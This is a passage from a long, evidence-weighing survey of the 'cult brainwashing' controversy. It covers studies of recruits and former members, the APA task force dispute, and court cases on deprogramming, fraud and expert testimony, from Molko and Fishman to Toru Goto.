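Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist in Berkeley, became the theory's best-known supporter. In 1979 she described discussion groups that about a hundred former members had attended. Many were depressed, lonely and indecisive, and feared the group they had left. Some slipped back for a while into the trance-like states they had experienced there. Clinicians came to call this "floating". Singer reported that most took six to eighteen months to get their lives working again.

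About three-quarters of Singer's participants had left their groups through conservatorships or similar court orders sought by worried families, and most of the participants had probably been deprogrammed. People who had left on their own and felt fine had little reason to come to a discussion group. Psychiatric Times' *Clinical Update Cults* suggests that mental health professionals are comfortable with the word "cult" perhaps because they are more likely to see the people who were harmed.

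Supporters of the theory knew about this problem, including Michael Langone, a psychologist at the American Family Foundation, an organisation critical of such groups. His *Research on Destructive Cults* acknowledges that clinical samples contain too many distressed people, and that samples from critics' networks contain too many people who have had deprogramming or exit counselling, its voluntary successor. Clark's and Singer's reports are good evidence that some people came out of these groups in a bad state, but they cannot show how common this was or how much of the distress the group had caused.

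### A thousand people at weekend workshops

Barker, who worked at the London School of Economics, studied people before they joined as well as afterwards. She recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011) that a member of the Unification Church suggested the study, and that she needed about two years to get the terms she wanted. These included money from Britain's Social Science Research Council and a full list of British members from which she could choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. BRIN, a database of British religious statistics, lists her questionnaire samples as 224 members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend.

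The workshops where the church supposedly brainwashed people were residential weekends. Guests had no contact with the outside world and could rarely talk to one another without a member present. Members often accompanied them even to the bathroom. *In God's Name* explains how Barker made the dispute testable. By her definition, a person makes a choice if they can see more than one possible future and use their own experience, values and interests to decide between them. If the workshop alone determined the outcome, everyone who attended should join.

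She followed more than a thousand people who attended workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90 per cent did not join. A review of her book in The Spectator (1984) reports that 10 per cent joined for more than a week, and 4 per cent were full-time members two years later. The table applies these rates to 1,000 attendees.

| Of 1,000 people at a workshop | Barker's rates | If the technique were irresistible and irreversible |
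|---|---|---|
| Join for more than a week | 100 | 1,000 |
| Are full-time members two years later | 40 | 1,000 |

The figures rule out the kind of power that Ted Patrick attributed to recruiters, but not a technique that overpowers only a few susceptible people. If 50 of the 1,000 were susceptible and another 50 joined because they liked what they heard, the total would still be 100. But anyone whom the workshop had changed irreversibly would still be a member after two years. The two-year figure therefore limits this group to at most 40 people in 1,000, and it would be that large only if none of the 40 had stayed for ordinary reasons.

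Barker compared the joiners with the people who left and with others of similar age and background who had no contact with the church. She found that the joiners were disproportionately white, middle-class and idealistic, and that many were already looking for a religious answer to the world's problems. This fits persuasion better than overpowering, because workshops that overpowered the weak should have produced joiners who were weaker or more suggestible than the rest. However, idealistic people can be manipulated too.

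Langone thought Barker's numbers showed the opposite of what she claimed. He called it remarkable that almost 4 per cent of the guests were still members two years after one weekend. He pointed out that only about 1 per cent of the people at Billy Graham's evangelical rallies came forward, and that those who did went home to their families and jobs. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the workshops had no effect, but it does not help to decide between the two theories, because both predict that a skilled and persistent group will recruit successfully.

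The American psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 people through similar workshops in the United States and published the results in 1980. About 71 per cent left within two days, and 9 per cent joined. The joiners had quickly formed stronger ties inside the group than they had outside it, and had taken up its beliefs. Of the thirty or so people who stayed longer than two days, nearly a third joined. Galanter's design cannot show whether longer exposure made people more likely to join or whether those who stayed were the ones who already liked the group.

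Galanter had also surveyed 237 members of the church, and 91 per cent remembered less emotional distress just after joining than just before. That relief could be a strong reason to stay. Their well-being was still lower than that of a comparison group of 305 non-members, and the evidence of improvement comes from the memories of committed members, who had reason to think well of their decision to join.

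The anthropologist Geri-Ann Galanti attended a three-day workshop in northern California under an assumed identity, expecting to find brainwashing. She reports in *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (1984) that she found none, but that members influenced her through subtle and powerful forms of socialisation. Recruiters there also concealed more than those in London, and Galanter wrote that recruitment around San Francisco was generally surreptitious. Barker's results are therefore much stronger evidence against Delgado's claim that recruits lose their capacity than against his claim that recruiters deceive them.

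Critics in Britain accused Barker of being an apologist for the church. She had attended conferences it sponsored and had defended other scholars who did so. She later admitted that scholars become less willing to publish damaging truths about a movement when they think it is being treated unfairly. But the church did not pay for her study, and a 90 per cent failure rate is unflattering to a movement that wants to convert the world. Some of her supporters have claimed too much for the results. Introvigne, who founded and runs CESNUR, a network of scholars that opposes the brainwashing theory, writes that the evidence "confirmed" there had been no mental manipulation. The number of people who joined cannot establish that, because the church could have used manipulation that failed with most people.

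### Leaving without help, and leaving by force

High turnover was normal. Barker estimated that 30,000 or more people may have passed through the Unification Church in the West during the 1970s, although it never had more than 10,000 full-time members there at once. When she followed up the first generation of children born to members, a large majority had left too.

The sociologist Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had voluntarily left three controversial groups. Some had begun to doubt after spending time away from other members, or after forming a couple in a group that wanted loyalty to the whole community. Others saw that the promised transformation of the world was not happening, or that leaders did not live by their own ideals. When Wright asked how they felt about their time in the group, 67 per cent said they were wiser for the experience and 9 per cent said the group had duped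 or brainwashed them. A few of those who said they were wiser meant only that they had salvaged something from a bad time.

Deprogrammers claimed to succeed in 75 to 85 per cent of cases. The sociologist David Bromley, a critic of deprogramming, studied attempts to deprogram Unification Church members, and Langone, who was on the other side of the dispute, surveyed parents. Langone (2005) notes that both studies found that about 60 per cent of the people left their group. The close agreement is reassuring, given the researchers' opposing sympathies.

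In 1982 Langone printed his questionnaire in a newspaper that reached about 1,500 parents of members, and 94 parents replied. They described 62 forced deprogrammings, which took eight and a half days on average. After 23 of these, or 37 per cent, the son or daughter went back to the group, although six of the 23 later left voluntarily. Langone warned that the sample was unrepresentative, since parents involved in lawsuits seemed especially likely to have replied. In an informal count in Montreal, members went back after eight of 23 deprogrammings, a similar rate.

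Some of the 60 per cent who left after deprogramming might have left anyway. Most of the joiners Barker studied left within two years without any intervention. Bromley found that the successes were mostly people who had only just joined or were already starting to drift away, the people most likely to leave on their own. Deprogramming certainly got some people out sooner, but it is much less clear how many of them would otherwise still have been members a few years later.

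A failed deprogramming could also leave a family worse off. Barker found that people who returned to the group after a kidnapping were often more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents. In Langone's survey, only seven of the 54 parents who answered the question thought deprogramming had done more harm than leaving their child in the group would have, though their children might have answered differently.

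### Why the studies of former members are hard to interpret

The sociologist James Lewis and Bromley tried to find out what caused the symptoms that Singer had described. If the group caused them, former members should have them however they had left. *The cult withdrawal syndrome: a case of misattribution of cause?* (Lewis and Bromley, 1987) compared former members by how they had left. Symptoms such as floating, nightmares and memory loss were least common among people who had left without counselling, more common after voluntary counselling and generally most common after forced deprogramming.

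The writers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman had reported the opposite in 1982. In their survey, deprogrammed people took an average of 14 months to recover, compared with 24 months for those who were not deprogrammed, and reported less than half as many long-term effects. Neither study assigned people to a way of leaving, so neither can show by itself what effect deprogramming had.

Deprogrammed and other former members are hard to compare because families chose whom to deprogram. Suppose that 30 of every 100 former members are troubled when they leave, and that deprogramming has no effect. If families have 20 of the troubled members and 10 of the others deprogrammed, 67 per cent of the deprogrammed group (20 of 30) are troubled, compared with 14 per cent of the rest (10 of 70). Deprogramming would wrongly look very harmful. The bias can also make deprogramming look better than it is, for example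 if families who could afford a deprogrammer also gave their children more support afterwards.

The psychiatrist J. Thomas Ungerleider and the psychologist David Wellisch interviewed and tested 50 current and former members for *Coercive persuasion (brainwashing), religious cults, and deprogramming* (1979). Some feared deprogramming, some had returned to their group after it, some had left because of it and some had left without it. People in these four categories differed in how long they had been members, how much they had resisted deprogramming and whether their parents were still married. None showed evidence of insanity or mental illness in the legal sense. All had contacted the researchers about deprogramming, so they were not typical members.

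The other difficulty is that deprogrammers and rehabilitation centres taught former members that the group had controlled their minds and that floating was an after-effect. Someone who had learned this explanation might report a moment of absent-mindedness as floating, while someone who had not might forget it. But the explanation might also be correct, and help a person notice a problem that others could not name. Barker notes that people who left on their own consistently described their groups less harshly than deprogrammed people did. This difference could reflect what happened in the group or during the exit, or what people learned afterwards.

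Researchers on both sides came to accept that these explanations compete. *The Individual Cult Experience Index*, published in the American Family Foundation's journal, lists family history, earlier mental health, manner of exit and contact with critics' organisations as possible causes of distress. Testimony is more useful when it concerns something other people can check, such as how many hours members slept or whether leaders opened their letters. It is less useful when it is an interpretation, as when a former member says she had lost her free will or a current member says she has not.

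In the 1990s Langone and his colleagues compared former members of the Boston Church of Christ, a group they considered abusive, with former Roman Catholics and graduates of an ordinary campus ministry. The former Boston members were more depressed, anxious and dissociated, and rated their old group as more abusive. Because leaving a religion or outgrowing a student group can also be upsetting, this comparison is better evidence that certain groups harm people than Singer's discussion groups could provide. It does not show that the group had taken away anyone's ability to choose.

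### The American Psychological Association's task force

In 1983 the American Psychological Association (APA) agreed to set up a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion and control. Singer chaired it, and its members included Langone and Louis Jolyon West, who wrote the "debility, dependency and dread" explanation with two others. The founding memorandum named the Unification Church, Scientology and commercial self-improvement courses, and raised the question of when people needed protection from coercive techniques.

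In 1986 the task force delivered a draft, Singer's *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion*. It covered religious groups, the commercial courses and unconventional psychotherapies. The APA's board on social and ethical responsibility first looked at it that autumn. According to *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986* (Thomas, 1986), most board members thought the report was good, but they decided to get independent reviews because the issues were so large.

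The two outside reviews were scathing. Jeffrey Fisher, a psychologist at the University of Connecticut, wrote that the area lacked good data and that the report's conclusions often did not match its evidence. In particular, he said no data supported its statement that a significant percentage of members had suffered harm. Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi of the University of Haifa compared parts of the report to a tabloid, and wrote that "brainwashing" was not a recognised theoretical concept and explained nothing. He had no sympathy for Moon or Scientology, but thought psychologists should deal with abuses in their own profession first.

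On 11 May 1987 the board rejected the report. The American Psychological Association's *Memorandum* (1987) said the report lacked "the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach" that the association required. It told the task force members not to imply that the association supported their views, and said the board did not have enough information to take a position on the issue. The memorandum did not rule out brainwashing or deny that groups used deceptive or harmful methods of persuasion.

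In February 1987, while the board was still waiting for the reviews, the association joined a legal brief in a California lawsuit against the Unification Church. The brief said that scientists did not accept the theory of coercive persuasion as applied to new religious movements. That spring the association's directors narrowly voted to withdraw from the brief. The American Psychological Association (1989) explained that they did so partly because the task force's report was still under consideration.

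Opponents of the brainwashing theory treated the memorandum as a rejection of the theory. In 1997 Introvigne wrote that the association had officially declared brainwashing theories about religious movements unscientific. The board had said that it could not take a position, but Introvigne argues in *Liar, Liar* that this statement referred to the broader question of unethical persuasion, not to brainwashing in religious groups. Lawyers relied on the episode when they asked judges to exclude Singer as an expert witness.

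Amitrani and Di Marzio (2000), in *"Mind Control" in New Religious Movements and the American Psychological Association*, replied that the board had rejected one report but left the question open. They belonged to GRIS, an Italian Catholic organisation that studies such groups, and their article appeared in the American Family Foundation's journal. They spent two months trying to get a copy of a memorandum that other scholars often cited. Langone told them that a lawyer had once given him a photocopy that lacked the paragraph about insufficient information.

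Amitrani and Di Marzio's reading is closer to the text than Introvigne's. Beit-Hallahmi's opinion of the word "brainwashing" supports Introvigne, but he was only one reviewer, and the board's own statement does not go nearly that far. The founding memorandum also named religious groups among its main examples, so it is hard to believe that the board meant to exclude them from "this issue". Still, the theory's leading supporters had spent about three years preparing their case and could not persuade reviewers that the evidence was adequate. In 1990 the association's division for psychologists interested in religion reconsidered the matter and found no consensus that research had shown that typical religious groups practised brainwashing.

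### Benjamin Zablocki's exit costs

Benjamin Zablocki, a sociologist at Rutgers University who had studied communes, thought his colleagues had dropped the subject of brainwashing too early. In 1997 he argued that sociologists of religion had in effect blacklisted the concept. He told Amitrani and Di Marzio that the APA had been right to stay neutral and that "the jury is still out". Over the next few years he proposed a version of the theory that Barker's figures could not refute.

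Zablocki gave up the claim that brainwashing explains why people join. He used the term for what a group with a charismatic leader may do to some existing members to make them reliably obedient even when nobody is watching. Leaving any close community can mean losing friends, a home or a job. Zablocki argued that intense indoctrination can also make leaving psychologically harder by rebuilding a person's identity around the group, so that leaving feels like destroying oneself. A member might then stay despite wanting to go, even without being physically confined.

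On this theory, the fact that 90 per cent of workshop guests go home is not evidence against brainwashing, because nobody has tried to brainwash them yet. High turnover is only weak evidence against it, since a group might use the process only on a small core of members. If the theory is right, members who have gone through the process should find it harder to leave than others with similar friendships, savings and prospects outside. Researchers could in principle check this by following members over time, although few groups would let them.

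Dick Anthony, who had criticised Delgado's sources and worked as an expert for religious movements in lawsuits, replied in 2001 that Zablocki had restated the old theory in vaguer words. He said that Zablocki claimed to build on the research of Lifton and Schein, but that their research did not support his description of people who had lost their will. Bromley argued that "brainwashing" and "conversion" were competing political stories about how individuals should relate to groups, so evidence alone could not decide between them. His point applies more to the labels than to the facts, since researchers can find out whether a group separates friends or threatens people who leave, whichever label they use.

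The harder problem for Zablocki is saying which exit costs are illegitimate. Leaving a convent, one of the ordinary institutions Schein used for comparison, can also be very hard. The size of the costs seems to matter less than how the group created them, for example by lying to members about the outside world or cutting them off from everyone else they could turn to.

A case that Barker studied for ten years comes close to what Zablocki had in mind. The woman, whom Barker calls Amy, joined a group through yoga classes because she wanted to combine spiritual practice with helping the poor. The group cut her off from her family and sent members who became close friends to different parts of the world. It also made her fast and sleep little, and told her to stop intellectualising when she had doubts. At a remote training centre in South America, her trainer sexually abused her in the name of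 teaching detachment. She came to believe that she had nowhere else to go, and eventually went to prison for her part in an attempted hijacking. Barker still refuses to call her a "brainwashed zombie", because no single moment or technique turned her into a terrorist. Zablocki's theory does not require such a moment, only that leaving gradually became harder for her.

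## Courts, expert witnesses and the end of forced deprogramming, 1983–2015

After *Katz* made it hard for parents to get legal control of adult converts, more of the court cases over brainwashing came from former members seeking damages from the groups they had left. The early suits failed. In 1983 a federal judge in Massachusetts dismissed a claim against the Unification Church, having found no precedent for treating brainwashing as a tort, a civil wrong for which the victim can sue. In 1986 a New York appeals court dismissed a claim over a young man who had left the church's training programme after a month and killed himself. The judges regarded fasting, chanting, lectures, confession and a strict timetable as common religious practices.

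### *Molko v. Holy Spirit Association*

Two former members did better in California because they complained of lies as well as pressure. The Supreme Court of California's *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988) recounts their allegations. David Molko, a 27-year-old law graduate, was new to San Francisco and unsure what to do next when two men at a bus stop invited him to dinner in January 1979. He asked whether they had a religious connection, and they said no. After dinner they showed him slides of a farm in the country and urged him to take a van there that was leaving in a few minutes.

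The farm, called Boonville, was a training centre for the Unification Church. Lectures, exercise and group discussion filled the day, and a member went with Molko everywhere, even to the bathroom. He asked again whether the group was religious, and a member again said no. When he wanted to go home, his hosts told him he was free to leave on a bus at three in the morning, but pressed him to stay. On the twelfth day a member told him the group was the Unification Church. She said that people who had heard bad things about the church would not listen if they knew its name beforehand.

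Molko stayed, donated $6,000 to the church, became a formal member and took the California bar examination at the church's suggestion. Deprogrammers hired by his parents seized him as he left the exam's last session, and three days later he gave up the church.

Tracy Leal, a 19-year-old student, met recruiters while changing buses in June 1979. She told them she did not want to get involved with a religious group, and later asked more than once whether they were "Moonies". After twenty-two days they admitted that they were, and she stayed with them until deprogrammers took her off a Los Angeles street that October.

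A trial judge had rejected Molko and Leal's claims without a trial, so the Supreme Court only had to decide whether a jury should hear them. Fraud requires that the victim justifiably relied on a lie. For the purposes of the case, the church conceded that its members had lied deliberately. But it argued that Molko and Leal knew the truth before they formally joined, and people who go ahead with a transaction after learning the truth usually cannot complain of fraud. Molko and Leal replied that by then the programme had made them incapable of refusing. The majority held that a jury would have to decide whether this was true, because experts disagreed. It did not rule on whether brainwashing exists.

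The church relied on *Katz*, in which the judges had refused to ask whether faith or coercive persuasion had changed someone's life. Justice Stanley Mosk, writing for the majority, thought the lies made this case different. The parents in *Katz* wanted power over people who still believed, in order to remove their beliefs. Molko and Leal were suing for themselves and accepted that their former faith had been sincere. A verdict for them would leave every member free to believe, worship and recruit openly, and would at most close "one questionable avenue" for finding new members.

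Deception also mattered because it undermined consent. Mosk compared a recruit at Boonville with a novice entering a monastery, who may go through much the same isolation and routine but knows what the place is. The majority could therefore object to using the techniques on people who neither knew about them nor agreed to them, without condemning the techniques themselves. It said that a political or social group that did the same would face the same liability. It also considered making brainwashing a crime, authorising forced deprogramming, and Delgado's later proposal that recruiters be required to obtain informed consent. It concluded that each would burden religion more than letting injured people sue.

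The opinion is weakest in its account of the danger. To show that the state had a strong enough interest, the majority wrote that many people exposed to coercive persuasion develop serious disorders, including schizophrenia. It cited Delgado's 1977 article, whose sources Dick Anthony had criticised. The majority could have argued more simply that people have an interest in not being tricked into spending weeks with a group they have tried to avoid.

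Leal's claim for false imprisonment failed. She accepted that nobody had restrained her or threatened her with force, and said she stayed because she believed her family would be damned in Hell if she left. All the judges agreed that threats of divine punishment are protected religious speech. But the majority let Molko try to recover his $6,000 on the ground of undue influence, a doctrine that lets a court undo a transaction if one party overpowered the other's will. The majority also let the church pursue a civil rights claim against Neil Maxwell, whom it accused of kidnapping and deprogramming Molko.

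The vote was 6 to 1, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting*. Justice Carl Anderson, who dissented on the main claims, thought the record showed two people making up their own minds. Molko had threatened to hit a member who was following him. He told other members he doubted that Moon was the Messiah, and when he made his gift he kept back several thousand dollars that he had not told them about. Leal said she stayed because the group gave her affection and a sense of purpose. In Anderson's view, someone who can still weigh a belief after discovering the lie can adopt that belief as their own.

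Anderson's larger fear was that juries would end up judging religions. The experts' signs of brainwashing included separation from family, guilt, discouraging criticism and a regulated life, and he found each of them in established churches. He expected a jury to see them as devotion in a familiar church but as mind control in an unfamiliar one. He also feared that disappointed believers would sue to get their donations back.

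Anderson was right that the majority had not kept belief out of the case as fully as it claimed. To find for Molko on everything after the twelfth day, a jury would have had to decide whether he stayed because of conviction or conditioning, which is close to the question the *Katz* judges had refused to ask. But Anderson's argument does not affect the first twelve days, which Molko spent at the church's camps because of a lie. A jury could have found that without any theory of the mind, although the damages might have been small. The United States Supreme Court declined to hear the church's appeal in 1989 and the parties settled, so no jury decided either question.

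### *United States v. Fishman*

Litigants who alleged brainwashing had to prove it, and the expert they called most often was Margaret Singer. The decision that did most to stop her from testifying was *United States v. Fishman* (1990), from the federal district court for the Northern District of California. Prosecutors had charged Steven Fishman with eleven counts of mail fraud for obtaining money between 1983 and 1988 from the settlements of shareholder lawsuits. He pleaded insanity and argued that the Church of Scientology's influence techniques had contributed to his state of mind. He wanted to call Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe. Ofshe was prepared to testify that Scientology had manipulated Fishman for years and used him as little more than a clerk in the fraud.

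Judge Lowell Jensen applied the rule from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which lets an expert rely on a scientific principle only if it is "sufficiently established to have gained general acceptance in the particular field". The rule allows some controversy about a theory, but the side that calls the expert has to show that the theory meets the standard. The judge only has to determine what the relevant scientists think of the theory, not whether it is true.

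Both sides had filed declarations from reputable psychologists and sociologists, in equal numbers. Jensen gave more weight to the professional associations. He noted that the American Psychological Association had withdrawn, for procedural reasons, from the brief opposing Singer's theory in *Molko*, and had later rejected her task force's report. The American Sociological Association had signed a similar brief in 1989 and then withdrawn after protests from members, including Ofshe. Neither association had endorsed the theory, and Jensen concluded that it was not generally accepted.

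Jensen dated the rejection of the report to October 1988, more than a year late, and left out the psychologists' decision not to take a position. Correcting these errors would not have helped Fishman, who had to show that experts accepted the theory, not just that they were neutral. Because the ruling was about acceptance, it is poor evidence that the theory is false. Jensen wrote that the experts disagreed about whether a consensus existed.

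Jensen reasoned that because nobody can observe free will directly, researchers infer coercion from how most people behave in a given situation. Almost everyone gives money to a mugger with a knife, but only some give to a harmless beggar. Jensen thought that persuasion without force or threats was like begging, and that scientists had no agreed way to tell when such persuasion removed a person's free will. Singer and Ofshe claimed they could identify how much non-physical pressure would overcome a person with a particular personality.

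The comparison is useful but leaves out the kind of case that troubled the court in *Molko*. A beggar does not hide who he is, keep the passer-by away from friends for two weeks or have the passer-by followed to the bathroom. These acts are not force either, but a court can establish whether they happened without measuring anyone's free will.

Jensen still allowed Singer to describe her examination of Fishman and give an opinion on whether he had been mentally ill, as long as she did not base it on her theory of thought reform. He excluded Ofshe completely, partly because Ofshe was not a mental health professional. Later judges cited *US v. Fishman*, as an Ohio appeals court did when it upheld the exclusion of similar testimony in *State v. Luff*. In 1993 the United States Supreme Court replaced the *Frye* rule in federal courts with a broader inquiry, in which judges also consider whether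 a theory can be tested, whether it has passed peer review and how often it leads to errors. Thought reform theory was no easier to admit under this inquiry, because its supporters had no agreed way of measuring what they claimed to detect.

### *Scott v. Ross* and the Cult Awareness Network

Former members were finding it harder to sue over brainwashing, but deprogrammers could still be sued on much simpler grounds. Jason Scott was 18 and belonged to the Life Tabernacle Church, a Pentecostal congregation in Washington State. His mother, Kathy Tonkin, had joined it with her children and then left, but her three eldest sons refused to follow her. She hired Rick Ross, a deprogrammer from Arizona, who persuaded the younger two, aged 16 and 13, to give up the church. Their mother could legally consent for them because they were minors, but nobody could consent for Jason, who was an adult.

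According to Phoenix New Times' *Cult Expert Must Pay*, three men seized Scott while Ross watched. They handcuffed him, taped his mouth and drove him in a van for more than two hours to a house by the sea. There, Ross argued with him about his church for five days, until Scott pretended to be convinced. His captors took him out to dinner to celebrate, and he slipped away and called the police. A jury acquitted Ross of unlawful imprisonment in 1994, after his lawyer argued that he had not controlled the men who restrained Scott.

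Scott then sued, and in 1995 a second jury awarded him $875,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages. Ross owed the largest part. The jury also ordered the Cult Awareness Network, a national organisation that warned the public about groups it considered destructive, to pay more than $1 million, although none of its four paid staff had taken part. Its link to the abduction was Shirley Landa, an unpaid volunteer who served as its contact for Washington State and had given Ross's name to Tonkin.

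In *Scott v. Ross* (1998), two of the three judges at the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the award. An organisation is liable for what its agents do within their authority, even if they are volunteers. Landa had seen Ross on television deprogramming a boy against his will. According to the majority, she had told Tonkin that the only way to deprogram Jason properly was to abduct him. The network had an official policy against involuntary deprogramming, but the majority thought its practice differed. A worker on its national hotline testified that he had given out Ross's number perhaps six times after the television programme.

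Judge William Schwarzer, dissenting, accepted that Landa was sometimes the network's agent but saw no evidence that she was acting for it when she spoke to Tonkin. Tonkin had reached her through a community hotline, which listed her under a different name, and had never heard of the network. Schwarzer compared Landa to a driver who delivers for two bread companies on alternate days. If the driver hits a pedestrian while working for one company, the other is not liable.

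In August 1998, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit refused the network's request for the full court to rehear *Scott v. Ross*, but seven judges dissented. Judge Alex Kozinski wrote for them that the majority had found the network "guilty by association". He relied on a 1982 decision in which the Supreme Court refused to hold the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, responsible for violence during a boycott that one of its officials had organised. Kozinski also pointed out that deprogramming a minor against their will is legal if the parents agree, so the network could have approved of Ross's work with children without approving the kidnapping of an adult. He found no evidence that it had approved the kidnapping.

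The dissenters seem to have the better argument on the network's liability. If Landa did recommend abduction, that is a good reason to hold her responsible, but it does not show that she spoke for an organisation her caller had never heard of. The verdict against Ross and his helpers is much easier to defend, since they tied up an adult and locked him in a house because of his religion.

By the time of the appeal, the network had declared bankruptcy, and a lawyer who was a Scientologist had bought its name, logo and telephone number in 1996. The Church of Scientology had campaigned against the network for years, and Scott's lawyer, Kendrick Moxon, often represented the church. The network's files filled 270 boxes and included confidential notes about families who had asked for help, according to The Seattle Times' *New Twist In Anti-Cult Saga* (1996). People who called the old number reached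 an organisation with a very different message. The Supreme Court refused to hear the network's last appeal in March 1999.

Scott, meanwhile, had made peace with the people who abducted him. In December 1996 he reconciled with his mother, dismissed Moxon and settled with Ross for $5,000 and 200 hours of Ross's time as a consultant. The Seattle Times' *Anti-Cult Group Must Pay Award* (1999) reports that Ross called the two of them friends. Scott forgave a debt, but the settlement contains no statement that Ross had been right to abduct him, so it does not amount to retrospective consent. Scott had told Christianity Today that the experience had not changed his faith at all.

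The size of the award frightened other deprogrammers, and forced deprogramming almost stopped in North America.

### *Riera Blume v. Spain*

In Spain, government officials helped with a deprogramming. In 1983 several families complained to the Catalan government, through the association Pro Juventud, that the group CEIS had completely changed their relatives' personalities. Police searched the members' homes the next year, and a judge ordered the release of six members, all adults, into the care of their families. According to the European Court of Human Rights (1999), the six were then taken to a hotel on police orders and shut in separate rooms, with a guard always present. People from an anti-sect group tried to deprogram them there. The confinement lasted about ten days, and officials came to question the six near the end.

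The six brought criminal complaints in Spain and lost. The trial court accepted that the accused had philanthropic and well-intentioned motives, and concluded that they had not committed false imprisonment. In effect, it accepted the argument that had worked for Ted Patrick in Seattle in 1974.

In *Riera Blume and Others v. Spain* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights found that Spain had violated Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows a state to detain people only on grounds set out in law. The families and Pro Juventud had carried out most of the confinement, but the court held Spain responsible because the confinement could not have happened without the police, who brought the six CEIS members to the hotel, and the officials who knew what was going on there. Having found the detention unlawful, the judges saw no need to rule separately on freedom of religion,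 so they did not have to consider what CEIS taught or how it recruited.

### Toru Goto's twelve years

Forced deprogramming lasted longer in Japan, where the police tended to treat it as a family matter. Relatives of Toru Goto, a member of the Unification Church, confined him in September 1995, when he was 31. They kept him in a series of apartments for more than twelve years, while they and outside deprogrammers tried to talk him out of his faith. He went on hunger strike several times. In February 2008 his family forced him out of a Tokyo apartment. He was badly malnourished and had not given up his faith.

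Goto's family maintained that he had stayed voluntarily to discuss his religion, and prosecutors decided not to charge anyone. He sued, and in January 2014 the Tokyo District Court awarded him about 4.8 million yen. That November the Tokyo High Court raised the total to about 22 million yen, then roughly $190,000, and held a professional deprogrammer and a Christian pastor liable for part of it along with the relatives. The Supreme Court of Japan let the judgment stand in September 2015.

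Goto's case shows how far the reasoning behind deprogramming can go if nobody sets a limit, because relatives who sincerely treat each refusal as a symptom have no reason to stop.

### Confinement and deception instead of belief

Across these cases judges became less willing to decide whether a person's beliefs were their own, and more willing to decide whether someone had confined or deceived them. Witnesses can testify about confinement and deception, and neither depends on whether the religion is a good one. Judges could also apply the same standards to both sides, so the Unification Church could face a lawsuit for hiding its name, and deprogrammers could face one for holding its members captive. The rule in *Peterson*, which excused parents who reasonably thought their child's judgment was impaired, was inconsistent with this approach.

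The courts' approach left some people without a remedy. A member who joined knowing what the group was might still face the psychological exit costs that Benjamin Zablocki described. Leal's failed claim suggests that an American court would not treat these costs as imprisonment, at least if they came from religious teaching. The courts in effect accepted this result because they did not trust themselves, or the available experts, to tell such a member from a contented one.

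The same approach protected critics of new religious movements, provided they gave up force. These rulings do not prevent parents from telling an adult daughter that her leader is a fraud, or from paying someone who can make the case better, as long as she is free to leave.

### Exit counselling

Some deprogrammers had already begun to work this way in the 1980s, partly for moral reasons and partly because abductions led to prosecutions and lawsuits. They called it exit counselling. It differs from forced deprogramming in that the person can leave, but the name alone did not guarantee this. Phoenix New Times' *Hush, Hush, Sweet Charlatans*, a profile of Ross that credits him with more than 250 deprogrammings, reports that deprogrammers preferred to be called "exit counselors".

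The counsellor normally begins with the family, weeks or months before involving the member. The counsellor studies the group and asks the relatives how the person joined, what has changed since and what they are afraid of. Some families turn out to need advice on keeping in touch more than an intervention. If the family goes ahead, the counsellor teaches them to listen and to avoid insults and ultimatums, since a member who feels attacked is likely to go back to the group and stop calling.

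The relatives then ask the member to talk with the counsellor, who often brings a former member of the same group. A typical intervention takes about three days, with several hours of conversation a day and breaks for meals and sleep. The counsellor introduces themselves and explains why the family called. The counsellor then goes through documents about the leader and the group's finances, former members' accounts and often Lifton's eight features of totalism, and asks the member to compare these with their own experience. The member can argue, check a claim or end the conversation. Some members leave the group, some return to it, and others ask for time to think.

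When it works like this, exit counselling is fairly close to rational persuasion. Critics object that a family can put heavy pressure on someone without locking them in. A young woman who comes home for a weekend may find her parents in tears, her brother just off a plane and an exit counsellor she has never met at the kitchen table. She may depend on her parents for money, or fear that walking out will end the relationship. She is free to leave in the sense that Leal was free to leave Boonville, but guilt may keep her in the room.

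Surprising the member is the hardest part to defend. Families have often kept the counsellor's visit secret until the last moment because they expected the group to coach the member or persuade them not to come. Molko's recruiters gave nearly the same reason for hiding their church's name. The deception is much smaller if the counsellor explains everything in the first few minutes, before the argument starts, but the member has still travelled there under a false impression.

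Defenders can reply that family feeling affects everyone's important decisions, and that an adult child may reasonably want to consider a parent's distress. This seems right about distress, but not about threats to cut off money or contact, which give the member a reason to agree that is unrelated to whether the group's claims are true. The member also usually goes back to people who will argue the other side, which a captive in one of Patrick's upstairs rooms could not do.

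Exit counsellors also face a conflict of interest, because the family chooses them, pays them and wants a particular result, while the member has agreed only to a conversation. A counsellor can reduce this conflict by telling the member that the family is paying and what it hopes for, getting the member's agreement before starting, making sure they have their own way home, and charging the same fee whether or not they leave the group.

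## Psychological coercion and talk therapy in the law, 2000–2026

The courts focused on confinement and deception, so they gave little help to people who said that psychological pressure alone had held them. After 2000, legislators in the United States and France made it a crime to exploit people through such pressure. In 2026, however, the US Supreme Court treated talk therapy as speech, which made it much harder for a state to forbid therapists to talk a client towards a particular change.

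### *United States v. Kozminski*

In 1983 officials found two men with intellectual disabilities, Robert Fulmer and Louis Molitoris, living in squalor on the Kozminski family's dairy farm in Michigan. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *United States v. Kozminski* (1988), both were in their sixties but responded to authority like children of eight to ten. They worked seven days a week, often for 17 hours a day, at first for $15 a week and later for nothing. The family physically abused them, told them not to leave, brought them back when they did and discouraged relatives and neighbours from contacting them. The Kozminskis' son once threatened to have Molitoris put in an institution.

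Prosecutors charged the family with holding the men in involuntary servitude. They told the jury that the family had brainwashed the men into "psychological hostages," and called an expert who testified that the men had undergone an "involuntary conversion" to complete dependency. The jury convicted, but an appeals court reversed the convictions and held that the trial judge should not have admitted the expert's testimony.

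New religious movements had a stake in the case, since their members often work long hours without pay. The International Society for Krishna Consciousness of California filed a brief, which the U.S. Department of Justice summarised in its own brief. The society accepted that psychological pressure could be relevant, but wanted the threat of physical or legal force to be the "principal feature" of any prosecution.

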